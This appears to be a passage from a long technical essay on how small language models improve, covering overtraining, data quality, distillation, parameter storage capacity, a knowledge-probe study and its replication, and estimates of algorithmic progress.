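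With these constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937. A 10-billion-parameter model has a larger error from its size, 0.1618. To reach the same loss, it must reduce the error from finite data to 0.0849, which takes about 14.5 trillion tokens. The following table repeats the calculation for other sizes, assuming compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to the 70B model |
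|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35B | 2.4 trillion | 67 | 0.84 |
| 10B | 14.5 trillion | 1,450 | 1.5 |
| 5B | 180 trillion | 36,000 | 9.2 |
| 4B | 1,030 trillion | 257,000 | 42 |
| 2.9B | Unlimited | – | Unlimited |

Matching the 70B Chinchilla model with a 10B model takes only about 50% more training compute. At 4 bits per weight, the 10B model needs 5 GB, while the 70B model needs 35 GB and doesn't fit on a 32 GB card. Matching Chinchilla with a 5B model takes about six times as much compute as with the 10B model, and about twelve times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3. Below about 2.9 billion parameters, no amount of data is enough to match Chinchilla, because the error from model size alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire reducible error.

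Developers accept the extra training compute because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) looks for the model that minimizes the total compute for training and use. In one example, a developer plans to train a 13B model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. Training a 7B model for longer instead would save 17% of the total compute. If demand is high enough, the best choice can be a model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

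Overtraining is now normal practice. OLMo-7B, an open research model, was trained on 17.5 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times what the rule suggests for its size.

The published constants are disputed, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and refitted the formula. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had distorted the predictions. The original fitting procedure had also stopped before it found the best values, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. The published constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is the most efficient ratio, which is why the 35B model in the table appears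 to need less training compute than the 70B one. The refitted constants imply a ratio of about 20, which is what the team used for Chinchilla itself.

The choice of constants greatly changes the answer for very small models. The next table repeats the calculation with four sets of constants, including one that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all of their runs.

| Constants | Tokens for 35B to match 70B | Tokens for 10B to match 70B | Smallest size that can match 70B |
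|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 2.4 trillion | 14.5 trillion | 2.9B |
| Published, before rounding | 2.6 trillion | 25 trillion | 3.9B |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.6 trillion | Impossible | 10.7B |
| Sardana and colleagues | 6.0 trillion | About 110,000 trillion | 8.9B |

Under the refit, matching Chinchilla with a model half its size takes 30% more compute, and a 10B model trained on the same kind of data can never match it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on balancing parameters and data. The dispute therefore matters little to a developer who wants to minimize training compute, but it could determine whether a tenfold reduction in size takes little extra compute or is impossible.

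Experiments with real models don't settle the question. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, giving the smallest up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the larger ones at most 1,000. More data kept lowering the loss throughout, but each further reduction took far more data than the last. A formula fitted only to runs of ordinary length predicted larger gains than they saw. The 5B row in the first table, at 36,000 tokens per parameter, is well outside the range they tested.

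All these calculations hold data quality and the training method fixed, but developers improve both. Llama 3 8B scored 66.6% on MMLU, close to Chinchilla's 67.6%, with about a ninth of the parameters and 22% more training compute. Under the published constants, an 8B model would need about 26 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, and Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion. Under the refit, an 8B model couldn't match that loss with any number of tokens. The comparison is loose because it sets exam scores against predictions of loss, but something besides the number of tokens probably helped Llama 3 8B.

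### Better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks that data explains most of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he points out that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 with almost the same architecture and training setup. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, some of which happened to contain mathematics or code, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

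He compares the two models to a child with no schooling and a child whose parents have drilled them for one exam. The drilled child does better on the exam even if both have the same aptitude, and the unschooled child may know many things that nobody tests. He suspects Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. This could explain why Qwen3-8B, despite much higher exam scores, did no better than Llama 3.1 8B at predicting the fresh text that Tan and colleagues collected.

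Such data is expensive. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each have annual revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it comes from large AI laboratories. The companies pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. More recently they have also built copies of websites and computer systems in which models can be trained.

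Millidge admits that his evidence is mostly experience, and he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind. It takes a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trains combinations of them from scratch, and scores the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

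That makes the factor for data more than three times as large, but because such factors multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms, which attribute about two thirds of the gain to data. The two improvements also overlap. Their product is about 44x, but using the newest data and the newest design together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over the six years.

The experiment is very small by current standards. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ operations trains a model of about 300 million parameters, while training a 9B model on 10 trillion tokens takes 54,000 times as much compute. Many changes to model design help mainly by keeping larger runs stable, so they would show little benefit at this scale. The experimenters also expect careful data selection to help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. In that respect, the result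 may apply better to models for small devices than to frontier models.

Overtraining is hard to combine with strict filtering, though, because overtraining a very small model takes more text and a strict filter leaves less. Repeating the filtered text dozens of times works less well than training on a larger, somewhat worse collection. Further filtering must also eventually stop helping, since most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl.

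Developers can get around this by having larger models write new training text. Karpathy argues, in 2024 remarks quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, that models have to get larger before they can get smaller. Web text mixes examples of thinking with many incidental facts, so a model that learns from it has to memorise a great deal. A large model can rewrite the text into a better form, the next model can learn from that and improve it again, and eventually a very small model could learn from a nearly perfect training set. He expects such a model to be strong by 2024 standards, but it might score slightly lower on MMLU because it would not remember all its chemistry.

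### What a larger model teaches a smaller one

In ordinary training, a model learns from the token that comes next in a passage of text. If the passage reads "She poured the coffee into the" and the next word is "cup", training adjusts the weights to make "cup" more probable. The loss for that token is −log q(cup), where q(cup) is the probability the model gave to "cup".

In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the smaller model (the student) learns to match them. The loss becomes

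−Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. From a single passage the student can now learn that "mug" was nearly as likely as "cup" and that "keyboard" was very unlikely. Each token therefore carries more information. A simpler method, which doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, is to have the teacher write text and train the student on it in the ordinary way.

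In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mainly at Apple, measured when matching a teacher's probabilities is worth the compute. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The student's loss depended on the teacher only through the teacher's own loss, so a large teacher with little training was as useful as a smaller one with more training if both predicted text equally well.

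"Distillation Scaling Laws" reports that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has other uses that justify training it, and if the student's training run stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training produces a better student for the same total compute.

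Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. With a 4B student, a 32B teacher and 10 trillion tokens, training the student takes 2.4 × 10²³ operations and getting the teacher's probabilities takes another 6.4 × 10²³, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A developer can run the teacher once, store the probabilities and use them for several students.

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation cannot give a small model a lower loss than ordinary training would reach with unlimited data. In terms of the Chinchilla formula, a good teacher helps the student approach the limit for its size with less training, but doesn't lower the limit. This holds for text of the same kind. The study used only English web text, so it doesn't cover teachers that change the data by writing clearer explanations or more useful problems.

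A better teacher can even produce a worse student, because a student can't imitate a teacher well when the teacher is too far ahead. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. Small students run into it with weaker teachers than large students do.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model of given quality by a factor of about 3 each year. Byrnes's most important claim for fixed machines is that most of this reduction comes from distillation. A reader replied that distillation should bring a one-time gain, because once every small model has a teacher, small models should improve only as fast as large ones.

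Byrnes replied that a better teacher can make up for a smaller student. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer frontier model may score the same as a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older, weaker one. So the number of parameters needed for a fixed score can keep falling as long as the teachers keep improving. This reply is sound, but it makes small models' progress depend on the frontier's. If the capacity gap also holds for text that teachers generate, the benefit would weaken as the difference in capability between teacher and student grew.

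Released models provide some evidence that distillation helps. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, NVIDIA's Minitron and Apple's models as families in which distillation worked better than ordinary training, though they also cite one report of the opposite. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use distillation for the strongest small models. But few releases isolate its effect. Mistral's small models of 2025, for example, combined distillation with pruning, so it is unclear from their scores how much distillation contributed.

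### Why frontier models shrank after GPT-4

The largest models went through a similar change. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, OpenAI's models grew from 117 million to 175 billion parameters in about two years, and Erdil puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 1.8 trillion. He calculates that the leading models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion if growth had continued at that pace. He estimates that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

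OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these figures, so Erdil infers them from speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at no more than 55 tokens per second, and GPT-4o cost $10 and ran at 100 to 150. A model of GPT-4's size could hardly have matched GPT-4o's speed at GPT-4o's price. Erdil says his estimate for GPT-4o could be wrong by a factor of two, which would still leave it much smaller than GPT-4.

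He gives several reasons for the change. Demand grew so fast after ChatGPT that the cost of running models became a large part of total spending, which favoured overtraining and distillation. The Chinchilla correction shifted compute from parameters to data. Reasoning tokens made speed more valuable, and synthetic data let developers use more compute per training token without enlarging the model. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, for example, training data grew from 2 to 15 trillion tokens while the parameter count stayed the same.

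So a smaller frontier model didn't necessarily cost less to train. Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, partly because he doubted that demand would jump as sharply again. In December 2024 he gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow by less than a factor of 10 over three years.

Evidence since then is incomplete. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as perhaps the only model by May 2025 with a clear tenfold increase in effective compute, and suggests that its returns looked somewhat disappointing. Among open models, total size has risen while active size has fallen. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model and the largest open one Erdil mentions, Kimi K2.5 and Inkling have more than twice as many total parameters but only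 about a tenth as many active ones. Both still have fewer total parameters than Erdil's figure for GPT-4. His main forecast remains unconfirmed because of secrecy about the leading closed models.

### What this means if frontier training stops growing

The gains are just as useful to a device's owner wherever they come from, and some don't require frontier models to keep growing. People can write new training examples, and developers can improve their data filters with the computers they already have. The Dwarkesh Podcast experimenters pass on a suggestion from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could speed up this work, since much of it is training on different data and comparing the results.

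This view gives no reason to expect small models to stop improving as long as frontier training grows. Developers can use each new generation of large models to train better small ones, and they can keep lengthening the small models' training until it costs too much.

If frontier training stopped growing, small models should keep improving for some time, because they have not yet learned everything they could from today's large models. Redwood Research guesses that AI progress in general would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth did. Companies could also give small models some of the compute planned for larger ones. But the compute needed for overtraining rises steeply as a model shrinks, and small models can learn only a limited amount from a teacher model that no longer improves.

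After that, progress would depend on new algorithms and on better data from other sources. At Byrnes's rate of 30% a year for the core algorithm, training efficiency doubles about every two and a half years. If parameters and data shared the gain equally, the number of parameters needed for a given capability would halve about every five years. Adding better data at the pace of the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, for a total of 1.57x a year, would shorten that to about three years. Both halving times are rough and leave out gains from reinforcement learning, for which Byrnes gives no rate, but they are at least ten times as long as the Densing Law's three and a half months.

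Data could also become the limit before compute does. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a LessWrong user who shared Millidge's essay expects developers to run out of data between 2028 and 2031 and progress to slow as a result, but gives no calculation. Whether this happens depends largely on whether text written by large models can replace text written by people, which the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment didn't test.

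## The view that skills compress into fewer parameters and facts do not

On this view, better training can fit reasoning, coding and fluent writing into fewer and fewer parameters, but it can't do the same for facts such as the year a small museum opened. Someone whose computer has a fixed amount of memory could then expect each new model that fits to reason better than the last while storing about as many facts.

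### The argument

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI-assistant company Pine AI, makes this argument in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which he posted in April 2026 and has since revised. It has four steps:

1. Some facts are arbitrary, so nobody can work them out from other facts. His example is that Hackergame, a computer-security contest at his university, began in 2014.
2. Storing an arbitrary fact takes a minimum number of bits. If an institution could have opened in any of 500 years, specifying the year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.
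3. A parameter can hold only a limited number of bits.
4. A model therefore needs more parameters to recall more arbitrary facts, however good its training.

Skills are different because one procedure covers any number of cases. A model that has learned long addition doesn't need to store the answer to every sum. Bojie Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures and those that handle language. He argues that better methods shrink only the last two groups. Recall could still improve a little at a fixed size, because weights no longer needed for skills could store facts. But if skills and language took up half of a model and shrank to nothing, the room for facts would double and then stop growing.

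The conclusion holds strictly only for a model that already stores as many facts as it can. If a model has spare capacity, better training can teach it more facts without adding parameters. The room for such gains depends on how much a parameter can hold and how close real models come to that limit.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented people. They generated biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people, choosing each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so that a model could know them only by storing them. They then trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch, showing each fact 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. The number of bits stored per parameter is

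R = [N log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people and P the number of parameters. N₀ is the 160 million names that the generator could produce, and S₀ is the roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of the other details. p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on names and details. A model that recalls every detail has p₂ = 0 and counts as storing log₂ S₀, or 47.6 bits, per person. A model that guesses the details at random has p₂ = ln S₀ and counts as storing none of those bits. With 10 million people, each name adds 4 bits, so the whole set contains about 516 million bits.

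The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, whatever their depth or width. At that rate, ten million biographies need about 260 million parameters. After further training, the models could also answer questions about the people, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, would contain 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated how many bits it takes to encode the training strings with the model's help and counted the saving as memorised:

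memorised bits = H(X) − H(X | θ)

H(X) is the information in the data, and H(X | θ) is the information still missing given the model θ. As the number of strings in the data grew, the difference between the two rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training left most of each weight's storage unused.

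The two figures differ partly because a fact that a model can use in an answer is harder to store than a string it only has to predict. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a still lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for models learning random labels. All three figures are amounts that small models stored in training, not proven limits. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, more than a thousand times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter model.

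If 2 bits per parameter holds at that size, an 8-billion-parameter model can store 16 billion bits, or 2 GB. That is enough for the details of about 336 million of the invented people, excluding their names. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so in principle all of it would fit at either rate.

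Actual models of this size know far less than that, partly because most facts appear too seldom in the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts shown 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special token, as a web address at the top of a page might, reduced that loss to a factor of 2. Since labelling the data differently made a tenfold difference to capacity at the same model size, "however good its training" is too strong for facts that training text rarely states.

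The limit still rules out steady exponential growth. A 16-bit weight can't hold more than 16 bits, so a model storing 2 bits per parameter can double that at most three times. At the Densing Law's rate, three doublings would take ten and a half months.

### Recall in released models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests how much real models know with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, who later replicated the work, quote an easy question about the capital of Portugal, a fourth-tier question about the year National Pingtung University of Education was founded (1940), and a fifth-tier question about the research field of the computer scientist Martina Zitterbart.

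Bojie Li set the tiers using six landmark models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark model answers it and the next smaller one fails. The hardest tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. He dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller model answered them and a larger one failed. Some of those questions were probably faulty, but dropping them also favours questions where size matters, which must strengthen the correlation somewhat.

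Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. The fitted line gives an accuracy of about 39% at 8 billion parameters and about 72% at 1 trillion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports the same kind of relationship on a separate test of 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but size accounts for only 79% of the variation in that test.

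To find out whether newer models know more at the same size, Bojie Li added the release date to the equation:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

N is the total parameter count. If the Densing Law applied to these questions, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by 0.0129 a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated monthly rise, β₂, is 0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Over the whole period, that is a gain of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 42 under the law.

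The result clearly excludes the Densing Law's rate, but not slower progress. The point estimate implies that the number of parameters needed for a given level of recall halves about every three years. At the top of the confidence interval, it halves about every 14 months. The data therefore show no detectable improvement, but they don't establish that there was none.

The same method gives very different results for tests that depend more on reasoning. Bojie Li collected developers' own scores for open models and estimated how much those scores rose at a fixed model size. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

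| Test | Models | Annual gain at a fixed size, in points | Variation that size alone accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.4 | 90% |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 93 | 1.1 | 91% |
| MMLU | 30 | 7 | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 10 | 69% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 24 | 52% |

The ordering is what one would expect if skills compress and facts don't. SimpleQA is a useful test here because Bojie Li didn't write or select its questions, but ten models is a very small sample.

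Another possible explanation for the ordering is that developers have worked hard on reasoning and not on obscure facts. One commenter on the replication doubts that training on very rare knowledge is worth the money. Beren Millidge believes developers replaced ordinary web pages with mathematics and code. If so, recall could have stayed flat because they sacrificed it for higher exam scores.

Differences between models of the same size suggest that most store fewer facts than they could. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B recall as much as typical models about four times their size. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scores like a typical 18-billion-parameter model, perhaps because it declines to answer many questions. *Predictable Confabulations* also places Llama models above the general trend and Gemma and Qwen models below it. A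 developer who prioritized recall could probably build a model that recalls several times as much as the average model of its size. That would be a one-time gain, but it might be large for the owner of a small machine.

Models also fail to recall facts that they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes these failures from failures to store the facts in the first place. The strongest models tested had stored nearly all the facts but failed to state 26–34% of them directly. That share fell to 11–12% when the models reasoned first. Small models mostly had not stored the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Better recall could therefore improve large models considerably without more parameters, but it would help the smallest models much less.

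Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy on Bojie Li's questions by an average of 2.3 points. The gains were largest in the middle tiers of obscurity, and there were none in the hardest.

### The replication

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturgeon and Chan reran the analysis, focusing mainly on the original paper's most widely shared claim, that recall reveals the size of closed models. The first version of the original paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters.

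Sturgeon and Chan found two serious faults. The original scoring subtracted a point for every wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero in a tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. Sturgeon and Chan calculate that this raised the scores of models with under 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, while models with over 500 billion rose only from 0.51 to 0.57. This flattened the line relating score to size, so each extra point of score implied a larger increase in parameters, and the size estimates for the top models became much larger.

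The other fault was in the 1,400 questions, of which they flagged 131 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. One question asks which country contains Cape Simpson, and the listed answer is Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica have Cape Simpsons too. For another, the listed answer is "programming languages" as the field of Dan Suciu, who is better known for his work on databases.

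After correcting both faults, they estimated GPT-5.5 at 1.5 trillion parameters. They don't believe that number either, and present it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to arbitrary choices. Bojie Li agreed in a reply to their post. He said AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

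The time trend stayed flat in every check. Sturgeon and Chan allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the reasoning variants, removed the open landmark models, and scored the answers with and without the floors. The monthly change was always within 0.004 of zero, whereas a doubling time of 3.3 months would predict 0.0117. The landmark models influenced which questions the test contains, and removing them from the analysis doesn't undo that, so new questions chosen without them would be a stronger check.

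They also dispute Bojie Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, arguing that he has shown only that it doesn't extend to rare facts. This seems right, though it means "capability density" is a misleading name for what Xiao and colleagues measured.

The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* corrects the scoring by giving zero for both wrong answers and refusals, which makes the floors irrelevant. It drops 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311, and gives broad size ranges for closed models, with GPT-5.5 now between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters. Bojie Li also withdrew an earlier claim that every model scores about zero on the hardest tier. The penalty for wrong answers had produced those scores.

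His filter still caught fewer questions than the replicators flagged. The revision also still uses Suciu as an example of a highly cited researcher whom few models recognise, though this may only reflect the disputed label. Another problem is that the new scoring treats a refusal as a lack of knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for its predecessor, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. If newer open models also decline more often, the revised trend understates their knowledge. Refusals probably don't fully explain the flat trend, because it was also flat under the original scoring, which favoured refusals over wrong answers.

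### Total parameters and facts

A mixture-of-experts model can store facts in all its weights, including the ones a given token doesn't use. Across the 41 such models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in recall and active parameters for 41%.

Sturgeon and Chan think this gap is partly an artefact, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a quantity that varies so little can't explain much. When they predicted the size of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. They still accept the conclusion, because a mixture with 600 billion total parameters recalls about as much as a dense model of that size, and far more than a dense model with 37 billion.

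Allen-Zhu and Li found similar evidence in controlled training runs. Their model with 32 experts used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as many facts. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B uses nearly the same share of its parameters. If the result carries over, Qwen's model can hold about as many facts as a dense model with 27 billion parameters while running at the speed of one with 3 billion.

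Recall per active parameter can therefore keep rising as long as developers add experts. On a fixed machine, this makes a knowledgeable model much faster to run but doesn't let the machine hold more facts.

### Medicine, programming and languages

Much of what people want from a model requires both skill and facts. In medicine, a model that understands the kidneys can work out that kidney failure raises blood potassium, but not that the usual adult limit for paracetamol is 4 grams a day. Exam questions about patients often require both, so scores should improve with better reasoning until missing facts cause most of the remaining errors. The intermediate rate of progress on MMLU, which includes medical subjects, is consistent with this.

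Programming libraries also contain many arbitrary choices, such as function names and the order of inputs, but programmers follow conventions, so a model can often guess a name it hasn't memorised. Tan and colleagues found that a newer model did better on code but worse on news than an older one twice its size, which suggests that common programming knowledge behaves like a skill. Functions that changed recently or belong to obscure libraries should behave more like Bojie Li's rare facts.

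Languages don't fit his division well. He counts vocabulary as part of linguistic competence, which he expects to compress, yet most words are arbitrary. Nothing about a dog explains why the German word for it is "Hund". Grammar is more regular, but languages also have irregular verbs and idioms that speakers have to memorize.

These kinds of knowledge may take up surprisingly little room. All the amounts in this table except the 47.6 bits per person are illustrative guesses.

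| Knowledge | Assumed amount | Bits | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 20,000 medicines, 50 facts each, 20 bits per fact | 20 million | 10 million |
| Vocabulary | 100 languages, 50,000 words each, 100 bits per word | 500 million | 250 million |
| Programming | 10,000 libraries, 1,000 functions each, 100 bits per function | 1 billion | 500 million |
| People | 1 billion people, 47.6 bits each | 47.6 billion | 23.8 billion |

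Even if the guesses for the first three rows are several times too low, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold that knowledge and still have room for skills, but it couldn't hold six details about each of a billion people. Capacity would then limit trivia much more than professional knowledge.

This assumes good training. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on mostly junk text, capacity for facts shown 100 times was only about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, the vocabulary alone would need 10 billion parameters. For specialist knowledge, how a developer prepares the data may matter more than model size.

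How well a model recalls a fact depends on how often its training text states that particular fact. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models recalled the names of prominent places and institutions 73% of the time but their founding years only 47%. They recalled founding years more often for journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, and less often for towns. Bojie Li's explanation is that bibliographies constantly repeat journals' names and dates, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its encyclopedia article.

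Developers can change these frequencies. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model rewrite each biography 40 times and found that training on the varied versions barely reduced a model's capacity to store facts. A developer could do the same with drug guides or software manuals to teach a small model a profession's facts more thoroughly than the web does.

### Looking facts up

A model doesn't need to store facts that it can look up. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text at six bytes per word, which fits on an ordinary disk and uses none of the graphics card's memory. Reading 5,000 tokens of search results with a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 9 × 10¹³ operations, or half a second at an RTX 5090's full 16-bit rate.

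Small models could gain a lot from retrieval, which means fetching relevant text for a model to read. On Bojie Li's fitted line, a 9-billion-parameter model would have to answer about 33% more of the questions correctly to match a typical trillion-parameter model. His hardest questions come from public databases of general facts and of researchers, so a model could look up the answers. He cites 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that the models failed to recall from memory. He excluded SimpleQA scores that developers had obtained with search from his comparison, because they would not have measured what the weights contain.

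Using a search tool well is a skill, so on this view small models should keep getting better at it. MiniCPM5-2B outperforms the larger Qwen3.5-4B at calling software tools, which is consistent with that prediction but doesn't show whether search makes up for missing knowledge.

Search results can be wrong, out of date or ambiguous. When Bojie Li checked samples of obscure database entries against the web, about 95% of the founding years matched but only 25% of the headquarters locations did, often because a company had moved. A search for Cape Simpson returns places in three parts of the world, and a model needs some background knowledge to tell which one the user means.

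A model also needs enough stored knowledge to identify what to look up. Given a list of symptoms, a doctor who has heard of a rare disease can check the details in a minute, but one who hasn't may never search for it. Searching for the symptoms can help if the model identifies which ones belong together and doesn't settle on a common illness first. A small model with knowledge of fewer diseases will miss more of these cases, even with a complete and accurate reference to search.

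Retrieval works best when a task depends on a few facts that are easy to identify, such as the inputs to a particular library function. The model can fetch one page of the manual and keep it in context while it writes the code. Retrieval works badly when a task draws on thousands of facts at once. A model writing in Finnish can't look up every word and ending, so it has to store most of the language in its weights.

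## How fast algorithms have improved: the competing estimates

Published estimates suggest that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 1.3 to 60 each year. In three years, a developer could match today's models with a little under half the training compute at the lowest rate, or about a two-hundred-thousandth of it at the highest. Most of the disagreement arises because the researchers held different things fixed (the loss on a standard text, a benchmark score, a price) and studied training runs that differ in size by a factor of a million.

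### Training compute for a fixed loss

The best-known rate is from the 2024 work of Ho and colleagues, who estimate that the training compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of 2.8x a year. They used 231 language models with scores on two collections of Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. To these scores they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula that replaces N and D with effective quantities:

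N_eff = N·e^(g_N(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates of effective model size and effective data. The sum of g_N and g_D is the growth rate of effective compute.

The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 6.3x to 1.8x a year. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten that predicted best widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The estimate covers only the main training run on text, so it leaves out later training on instructions or reasoning. It also can't separate better algorithms from better data.

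Newer models in the data usually had both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000x, but the data contain no direct example of a gain even half that large. Observing one would require training a 2014-style model with an enormous amount of compute. Ho and colleagues therefore warn that some inventions may help only at large scale, and that their work is not compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform like much larger ones. Epoch AI, in its summary, also cautions against applying the rate to small compute budgets.

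### Why the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000x. They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they swapped one part of a modern training recipe for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

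| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's computation, not after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW in place of plain gradient descent (two ways of adjusting weights) | 1.67x |
| Rotary in place of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU in place of GeLU (functions applied inside each layer) | 1.17x |
| A simpler formula for rescaling signals | 1.09x |
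| Different schedules for the size of weight adjustments | Under 1.05x |

These gains don't multiply. When the experimenters reverted four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. They attribute the gap to old parts performing worse in an otherwise modern model than in the systems they were designed for, which would mean that ablations exaggerate what each invention contributed.

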